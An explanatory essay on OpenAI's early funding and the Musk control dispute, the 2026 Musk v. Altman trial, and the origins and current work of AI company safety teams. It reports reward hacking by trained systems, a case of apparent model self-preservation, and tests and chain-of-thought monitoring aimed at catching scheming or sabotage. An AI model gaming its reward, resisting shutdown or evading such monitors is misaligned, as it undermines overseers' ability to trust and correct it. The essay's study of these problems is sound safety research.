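Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) attributes the whole pledge to Musk, as did OpenAI (2025) in a court filing. His email is closer to a guarantee on money the group hoped to raise together. The distinction did not matter much in the end, because neither he nor the others came close to $1 billion.

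| | Promised or planned | Given |
|---|---|---|
| All backers, December 2015 | $1 billion, eventually | About $46 million in revenue, 2016–17 |
| Musk, February 2016 | $20 million a year for three years | $38 million in all |
| Altman, February 2016 | $10 million a year | $3.75 million in cash, plus stock he gave to staff |

OpenAI's working budget was far below the public figure almost from the start. In February 2016, Musk and Altman expected $35 million a year from all sources, or about $105 million over three years, according to The Verge. OpenAI's tax returns list revenue of about $13 million for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, mostly from gifts and grants. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, put Musk's gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017. The 2016 gifts exceed OpenAI's entire reported revenue for that year, probably because some of the money went through a second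 charity, YC Org, while OpenAI had no legal entity able to receive it.

Musk had written on social media that he gave OpenAI about $100 million. Under questioning in court, he said it was $38 million and that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's figure, which comes from his testimony.

The pledge was not necessarily a lie when Musk made it. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, too few to spend $1 billion. But the founders had chosen the number to look competitive, and they had no binding commitment for the money when their costs began to climb.

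### The quarrel over control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's researchers thought they needed far more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June that nearly all progress now came from running big experiments quickly. In July, Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He expected the expansion to cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. The request came to about half of OpenAI's 2017 revenue. He also thought that less than $10 billion of hardware, a ceiling ten times the original pledge, would eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

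These requests were part of Sutskever's list of four things OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best AI results each year, more GPUs, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research. In the same message, he predicted that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August. Researchers are still working on it nine years later. OpenAI already had a safety team when he wrote this, but the organization's leaders seem to have believed that making AGI safe was mostly a matter of building it first, and that the remaining technical problems were manageable.

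Donations could not pay for this, and all four men considered starting a for-profit company. In December 2016, Musk had already told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake. The four men could not agree on who would control the new company.

In late August, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk through his adviser Shivon Zilis that they could accept his control for two or three years. They wanted an ironclad agreement, however, that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk told Zilis that this was very annoying and that Brockman and Sutskever should start their own company. At about the same time, he agreed that Birchall should keep withholding his quarterly donation of $5 million.

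The negotiations continued anyway. A draft share table from September gave Musk 51.2% of the company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, while the other three men would hold one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as new investors and independent directors joined. On a board of 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes.

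The rules he proposed did not guarantee that. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of the first board of seven could block a newcomer. If Musk filled his four seats with allies, they could keep a four-to-three majority for as long as they liked by blocking every newcomer. The other founders could block newcomers too, but that would only have preserved Musk's majority.

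On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, even though he claimed not to want it. They shared his fear that Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one. They also did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

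Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He gave a similar account in court, saying that the others had broken their agreement and wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible, according to Bloomberg. Brockman and Sutskever's email partly supports this, since they admitted in it that the prospect of financial returns had affected their decisions. But they sent it knowing that they might lose both Altman and Musk, who provided most of OpenAI's money.

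The founders kept the nonprofit for the time being. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant earlier that year, and Altman told Zilis that Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit company and might give more if they dropped it. In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google. With Karpathy's support, he argued that the only hope was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose profits could pay for the research. The others declined, and Musk left the board in February.

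OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, saying that it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Hoffman and Khosla Ventures led the first round. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

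### Weighing the motives

The founders' fear of the technology seems real. They wrote about it when they had no audience to impress, and it continued after the launch. In January 2018, while trying to persuade Musk to stay, Brockman wrote that they should put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and listed safety work and nonprofit status among the ways to keep it. He evidently saw no conflict between believing in safety and benefiting from a reputation for it, and there need not be one. But because promising safety work could also help OpenAI's reputation, the amount the founders promised doesn't show how sincere they were.

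Fear of AI alone cannot explain why OpenAI's founders built another laboratory, though. They could have given the money to MIRI or to university researchers, as Musk did with $10 million earlier in 2015. The founders argued that AI was coming regardless and that only people at the front of the field would have any influence over it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter likewise states that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This reasoning is plausible, but people who already wanted to build AGI would also find it convincing, and Altman's initial plan was to build it before anyone else.

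Fear about who would control AI fits the record better. It explains why the founders singled out Google, why they chose a nonprofit and why the 2017 talks collapsed. Brockman and Sutskever were worried enough to oppose Musk, their largest donor. Musk was less consistent. He wrote in 2016 that he had helped create OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI, but a year later he asked for a majority of its shares and the right to choose most of its first board.

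Musk's rivalry with Hassabis is hard to separate from that fear. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because of what he called its one-mind-to-rule-the-world philosophy. Mallaby reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, and that his evidence included a computer game named *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. By the time Musk left OpenAI's board, Zilis was urging him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, but he doubted that he could. According to messages that The Verge lists, he planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and told her that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on Tesla's AI.

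Musk's later conduct also suggests that he wanted to build AI and be in charge of it. In 2023 he founded xAI, a for-profit developer. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created some risk, and agreed that xAI had the same problem.

For DeepMind's founders, the wish to build AI probably came before concern about safety. They had no hated rival to keep up with in 2010. Safety influenced the terms on which they would build AI, and they kept asking for outside oversight after selling the company. OpenAI's founders started when they did because they distrusted DeepMind and its owner. Hassabis had hoped that a shared fear of AI would bring the best researchers together in one place, but it helped produce a competitor instead.

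### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and as much as $134 billion in damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

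The case depended partly on what the founders had meant by their mission. OpenAI told the court that it had had one mission since 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. On this view, the nonprofit was a means to that end, and the founders could change it when it no longer raised enough money. Musk thought that the nonprofit was part of the promise. The 2015 announcement gives his view some support, since it describes a company free of any need to generate a financial return. OpenAI's wording in court is much closer to that of its 2018 Charter, which came out after the founders had spent a year looking for other ways to raise money.

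Musk's messages damaged his case. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit, before settling on an independent charity. In 2017 he texted Zilis and others that they should get going on a for-profit OpenAI, and that September one was incorporated as a public benefit corporation. He told the court that he had never objected to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. That position is consistent, but his objections in 2017 were mainly about who would own the company and whether he could trust the others.

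Musk also had no written agreement setting terms for his early donations. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he relied on his understanding of the mission and on OpenAI's corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions and that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever.

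On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not rule on the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited any right to complain by trying to hire away its staff.

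The timing question was fairly easy to settle from the documents. The American Bazaar gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for Musk's three claims, and a claim failed if the harm he alleged had happened before its date. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 language model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He texted Altman in October 2022 to call the company's new $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch", but by then he had been making much the same complaint for two years.

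Both sides have since claimed that the verdict settled more than it did. OpenAI says on its website that a jury found against Musk after carefully weighing all the evidence, but the jury never reached the main accusation against Altman and Brockman, so it did not clear them of it. OpenAI also attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy, regret at leaving and a wish to derail a competitor. Some evidence supports the last motive. In February 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, a group led by xAI offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

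Musk dismissed the result as a calendar technicality and said he would appeal. The Decoder (2026) quotes him as saying that the two men had without question stolen a charity and the only question was when, but no court has found that they did.

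## Why did AI companies build safety teams, and what do the teams do?

Altman's plan for OpenAI made safety a first-class requirement, but the company's first safety team was tiny. Dario Amodei, the physicist who led it, told Wiblin (2017) in July 2017, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, out of about 55 staff, and that a third researcher was about to join. The two made up 3.6% of staff, close to the 3.4% in Olson's rough count of safety staff at four AI companies in 2026. The early numbers are too small to prove much, but they don't suggest that companies now devote a larger share of their staff to safety than OpenAI did at the start.

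DeepMind's team was about as small. Business Insider named Jan Leike, Pedro Ortega and Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as three early members. At Google Brain, then a separate AI research group inside Google, safety work began with a paper on what safety teams could study. Amodei wrote much of it there, shortly before he moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016.

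### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Many AI researchers at the time thought long-term safety was too speculative to study. Introducing an interview with Amodei in *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalls that researchers at four White House symposia that summer often insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman acknowledged that many of their colleagues wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet.

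*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focuses on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from mistakes in how people design or train a system. It barely discusses superintelligence. It describes five problems, grouped by where the mistake occurs, and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the mistake occurs | Problem | What the robot might do |
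|---|---|---|
| The designer sets the wrong goal | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The designer sets the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Checking the right goal is too expensive to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The goal is right, but the robot learns badly | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
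| The goal is right, but the robot learns badly | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office |

Researchers could study all five problems on systems they already had. The CoastRunners boat that drove in circles for points is a real case of reward hacking.

To prevent side effects, a designer can penalise a robot for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The crudest version penalises any difference from the starting state, so the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Each proposal is specific enough for someone to test it and show where it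 fails, which was rarely true of earlier arguments about superintelligence.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a practical framing partly to reach sceptics. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of AI safety as very hypothetical and speculative. But some of the paper's authors took the extreme scenarios seriously. Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AI, handled badly enough, could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, which already treated advanced AI as a serious risk.

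The approach depends on weak and powerful systems failing in similar ways. Amodei thought that a wrongly specified goal was the same mistake in a video game as in a superhuman machine. This is plausible for side effects and reward hacking, but none of the five problems directly covers the case that worried Bostrom most, in which a system behaves well only because it knows it is still too weak to succeed by behaving badly. Researchers could not study that case experimentally in 2016 because no system understood its own position well enough.

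### Learning from human preferences

The first joint project of the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams came only 18 months after the quarrel between Hassabis and OpenAI's founders. The resulting paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), dealt with goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had lectured on superintelligence in 2009, was one of the six authors.

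In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its designers have specified. Christiano and colleagues replaced that reward with one learned from human judgements:

1. The program acts in a game or simulator, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
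3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour the person prefers.
4. The program trains to maximise the predicted reward, and the person judges new clips as its behaviour changes.

The predictor assigns a score to each moment of a clip. If the scores in clip A add up to a, and those in clip B add up to b, then the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

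P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal totals give a 50% chance. If A is ahead by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it is ahead by two, it is 88%. Chess ratings similarly turn the gap between two players into a probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the person's actual choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never goes above 95%.

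To save people's time, the researchers trained several predictors and mostly asked people to compare clips on which the predictors disagreed. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but it did better than ordinary training in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

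In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

The researchers learned as much from the failures. In one set of Pong experiments, people gave feedback only at the beginning of training. The program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the predictor had to guess about situations that no person had judged, and the program exploited the predictor's overestimates.

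Another program was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand, but it put the hand between the object and the camera so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. A program trained on human approval learns to do what looks right to the person judging, so it does worse if that person is easy to fool, and more feedback from the same person doesn't correct this.

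### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its largest effect has been on language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next piece of text in documents taken mostly from the internet. Someone who typed a question might get a list of similar questions instead of an answer, because that is a likely way for a web page to continue.

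*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used RLHF to fix this. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a reward predictor on these rankings, then trained the model to produce answers that the predictor scored highly. Christiano co-wrote the paper with Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

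They called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text. The extra training needed less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

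A model more than 100 times smaller costs far less to run, and customers liked it better. Both advantages were very valuable to OpenAI, which sells access to its models. It made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022 and used much the same method for ChatGPT that November.

Commercial need explains this later success, but not why the first teams existed. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no chatbot to sell, and DeepMind had no paying customers for its work on simulated backflips. In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that better ways to communicate goals would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do, and would also help with the worries about misaligned AI that Bostrom and others had raised. Those worries got the research started, and its practical uses help explain why companies with little interest in superintelligence adopted it.

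Some people who worry about existential risk think the success of RLHF did harm, because it made chatbots profitable and intensified the race to build stronger models. Christiano answered in 2023 that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that safety researchers needed simple methods like RLHF before they could test better ones. He is probably right that chatbots would have arrived anyway, since the commercial reward was so large. But if companies would have done the work without safety researchers, RLHF is a weaker example of what safety teams add.

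### What a safety team does now

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind has published more about its work and structure than most safety teams. It concentrates on existential risk, while other teams handle the everyday safety of Google's Gemini models. In August 2024 it had two branches. AGI Alignment studied how to make advanced systems pursue the right goals, and Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous abilities and ran the company's safety framework. The team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted, after growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

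Much of the alignment work addresses the weakness that the robot hand exposed. If people cannot judge what a model has done, they cannot train it with their judgements. The team proposes amplified oversight, in which AI helps human judges. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent cannot find the flaw. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a way round this. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the dishonest debater must then point to an estimate that is wrong. It will struggle to do so because its argument is too confusing for it as well.

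AI help can also make people worse at judging AI output. The team studied people checking facts in AI output and found that evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot. But showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

The team's interpretability work has become more practical. The team had focused heavily on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise. It found that the technique mostly failed to help with real tasks, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. It now also builds probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity as it runs and flag possible misuse. In another project, researchers investigated cases in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour.

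The team also prepares for models that might work against their developers. It monitors the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model needs this text for hard tasks, so it should contain useful evidence about any complicated plan. The team runs tests that give a model a realistic opportunity to commit sabotage. Shah and Farquhar expect these tests to catch early, clumsy schemers, but probably not very competent ones.

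Rohin Shah, who leads the team, says its main difficulty has shifted from finding good ideas to getting them into Gemini. In a December 2025 interview that Wiblin summarises, he estimates that a new model has to satisfy about 100 requirements, including speed, languages, following instructions and safety. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. He therefore advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic towards safety proposals rather than hostile, because they care but can make only a few safety changes at a time. His description fits a company where safety staff have to persuade product teams, and it suggests that a company's published research is a poor guide to how much safer its models become.

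The team has moved closer to those product teams as a result. It used to avoid work on current Gemini models because they seemed poor guides to the dangers of future ones. Shah and Farquhar now think that today's models may be similar enough to the first models that can greatly speed up AI research. In their recruitment post *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) still say that a focus on much more capable systems sets them apart from the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they admit that it made them late to some useful work on present models. DeepMind's team has come part of the way towards the view Amodei argued for in 2016, that safety work should start with existing systems.

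### How large are the teams in 2026?

The size of Google DeepMind's safety team has become harder to estimate. Shah and Farquhar give no headcount in their July 2026 summary, and write that Frontier Safety has spread from their team to a very large number of others across Google. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety groups, including ones for interpretability, risk assessment and loss of control. If each had five to ten people, the total would be 35 to 70, but that is only a guess. Shah said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

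Excluding OpenAI and xAI, Olson's 2026 tally includes roughly 170 safety staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, while the 2025 headcount lists 70 for the same two companies. Microsoft said in 2024 that more than 400 of its people worked on "responsible AI", but that includes work on fairness and privacy, and many of them had other duties. Because these figures use different definitions of safety, ranking companies by them would mostly reflect those differences.

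Companies also differ in where they place the teams. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (Miao, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. He wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. Researchers who work more closely with the people building a model can influence it sooner, but they may find it harder to oppose a launch that their own manager wants.

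### From a test result to a release

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards to apply when its models show certain abilities in tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, including one for cyberattacks, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company protects it better. The company tests its models to see whether they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for security measures that make the model harder to steal and deployment measures that make it harder to misuse.

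The second version of Google's framework added a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say was a first for any company. The third added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and version 3.1 added lower levels with lighter rules for less severe risks.

One example of the process is the cybersecurity assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Shah described the assessment in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

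The model solved 11 of 12 challenges in one set, one of them by an easier route that the test's designers hadn't intended. The company consulted specialists, who thought the model could probably have managed the harder route too, so that result counted as a success.

Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, despite its score of 11 out of 12. It relied heavily on a second test that was still under development. The additional safeguards tied to the critical level were therefore not required, and Google released the model.

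However, Google started working on safeguards before any model had crossed the threshold. Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with getting the company to start early, particularly on probes, which were complicated to add because they affected so many parts of the system that runs Gemini.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, objected that the company had published no scores from the second test. Shah replied that the test would change, so if the company published scores, it would have to explain in its next report why the old and new results were not comparable. He was confident that the test was good enough to rule out the critical level. He may well be right, but outsiders could see Gemini 3 Pro's score only on the first test, which it nearly passed in full, and not on the second, which justified its release. The report is therefore weak evidence for anyone who doesn't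 already trust Google.

Mowshowitz also suspected that companies raise the threshold for what counts as dangerous as their models improve, so that each new model turns out to be acceptable. Shah said the company had changed its tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 because it now understood the danger better. He conceded that this is hard to tell apart from moving the goalposts. One way to tell the two apart would be to publish the new threshold before training the model it applies to.

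Shah is sceptical of that kind of binding promise. Two or three years earlier, he said, many people wanted companies to add alignment research to the text that models learn from, so that the models could help with it. Many researchers now prefer to remove it, because a model might learn from it how to behave like a malicious AI or how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy. This is a good argument against promising particular techniques, but a much weaker one against promising to publish results or to let outsiders check them. Shah favours outside auditors who can see the actual tests.

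Some tests for everyday harms affect launches more directly. Before every launch, Google checks whether a model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah says the company will not launch a model if its results are bad enough.

### Customers, recruits and the law

Commercial motives most easily explain the everyday tests. A chatbot that encourages suicide or insults its users is bad for business, whether or not its maker worries about superintelligence. Businesses also need models that follow instructions reliably. These needs explain much of the safety staff at the large companies, particularly those who train models to refuse dangerous requests. They explain research on debate or scheming less well, because that research earns little today and companies could cut it without most customers noticing.

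Some of that research makes more sense as a way to attract staff. OpenAI ended its 2017 post about the backflipping robot by inviting readers to join its safety team. Amodei said he had joined OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research. Farquhar and Shah look for people who believe that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Many such people would not work at a company without a serious safety team, and some are excellent engineers. But safety teams help with recruitment only because many researchers were already worried about AI, so this explanation depends on the fear of AI more than it competes with it.

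Legal duties came too late to explain the first safety teams. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By then, DeepMind had employed safety researchers for about nine years, and all three leading companies had published safety frameworks.

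California's law largely made an existing practice mandatory. It probably matters more to companies that would otherwise do little, and to safety staff who need a reason that a product manager cannot ignore. The European fines give those staff a strong reason, since 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion is more than $10 billion. California's $1 million fine would pay for only a few safety researchers for a year.

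Companies may also do safety work to influence the rules or to avoid stricter ones. Farquhar and Shah say their team tries to anticipate regulation and build the technical tools it would need. That can lead to better rules, but it also favours tests that Google already knows how to run. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. They may be trying to agree on standards that no company would risk adopting alone, to persuade governments that companies can regulate themselves, or both.

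### The charge of safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for work that makes a company look safer without making its AI safer. One version of the charge is that researchers present ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by comparing dozens of language models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Each model's general ability was a single score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

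Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general ability. One was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Another measures knowledge of ordinary moral judgements. A company can improve its scores on these simply by building a more capable model, and can then advertise the improvement as safety. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse, since they knew more. Other properties, such as some forms of bias, were only weakly related to general ability.

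A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Whether calibration appears to improve with general ability can depend on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, closely tracked general ability because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone did not closely track general ability. The researchers recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

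A safety property still matters if it is closely linked to general ability, since people are better off with a truthful model whatever made it truthful. But the finding suggests that companies will make progress on some problems without safety teams, so the teams should get less credit for that progress. RLHF does fairly well by this standard, because size alone had not solved the problem. Raters preferred answers from the small version of InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

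Before anyone had made money from safety research, Amodei thought it should also be valuable as ordinary AI research, because researchers learn faster when they can see whether their methods work (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). He still expected companies to do too little of it, since more of the benefit would come in the long run. This prediction was wrong for RLHF, which the whole industry adopted within a few years. It fits the conference papers better, since very few of them are mainly about scheming and deception.

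The other version of the charge is that companies put on a show of caution. Shah shares the worry but blames the problem partly on outside pressure. If critics reward a company for spending 1,000 hours on testing, he argues, it can hire contractors for 1,000 hours and ignore what they find. He would rather have critics judge companies on work that reduces danger. That standard is hard for outsiders to apply, because a company usually knows much more than its critics about which work reduces danger.

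DeepMind's record is hard to explain as pure show. It funded a safety team from 2016, when few customers or regulators were asking for one, and the team later dropped a favoured line of interpretability research after reporting that it had mostly failed. AI companies now face much stronger commercial pressure, including those that began with safety as a stated purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

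In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes a snapshot of how it divides its computing power and says it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations. These evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and would verify its safety practices and report incidents. With similar access at Google, an outsider could have checked the unpublished test that cleared Gemini 3 Pro.

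## Why did researchers leave to found rival AI companies?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Both groups said they wanted to make powerful AI safe, and both decided to do so by building it themselves. As with OpenAI's founders, fear of AI alone doesn't explain that choice.

### The split at OpenAI

By 2020, Dario Amodei, who had once led OpenAI's tiny safety team, was its vice president of research. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. In late December, OpenAI announced that Dario was leaving with a handful of colleagues and that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The Amodeis started Anthropic soon afterwards with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

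Five of these seven, all but Daniela Amodei and Olah, helped write the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, so they had not left because they objected to building large models. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that his group had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell its models, two other common explanations. He had been involved in selling GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take some people you trust and pursue your own. In 2023 he had told *Fortune* that the group believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values.

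Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a less personal account of the founding that does not mention Altman or any quarrel. He writes that he had wondered whether to work on AI at all, and concluded that how dangerous it is depends on how people build it. In his view, a company that built AI carefully could therefore reduce the risk from other developers' models as well as its own.

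Ilya Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI, described a struggle over jobs in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Asked about a memo he had written on Altman's conduct, he testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. Such demands could reflect ambition or a belief that the company's leaders would mishandle dangerous technology.

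The 2026 trial concerned promises to Musk, who left OpenAI's board almost three years before the Amodeis left the company, and it added little about their departure. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that the trial did confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, in the few days after OpenAI's board removed Altman. The companies would have had little reason to discuss merging if they had disagreed about whether to build advanced AI. The talks fit better with a disagreement over who should be in charge of building it.

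Far fewer private messages have become public about this split than about OpenAI's founding, so the founders' accounts of it are harder to check. But their statements suggest that distrust of OpenAI's leaders mattered at least as much as any particular safety policy, just as distrust of Google had helped to start OpenAI.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The purpose includes building AI, so Anthropic can train ever stronger models without departing from it.

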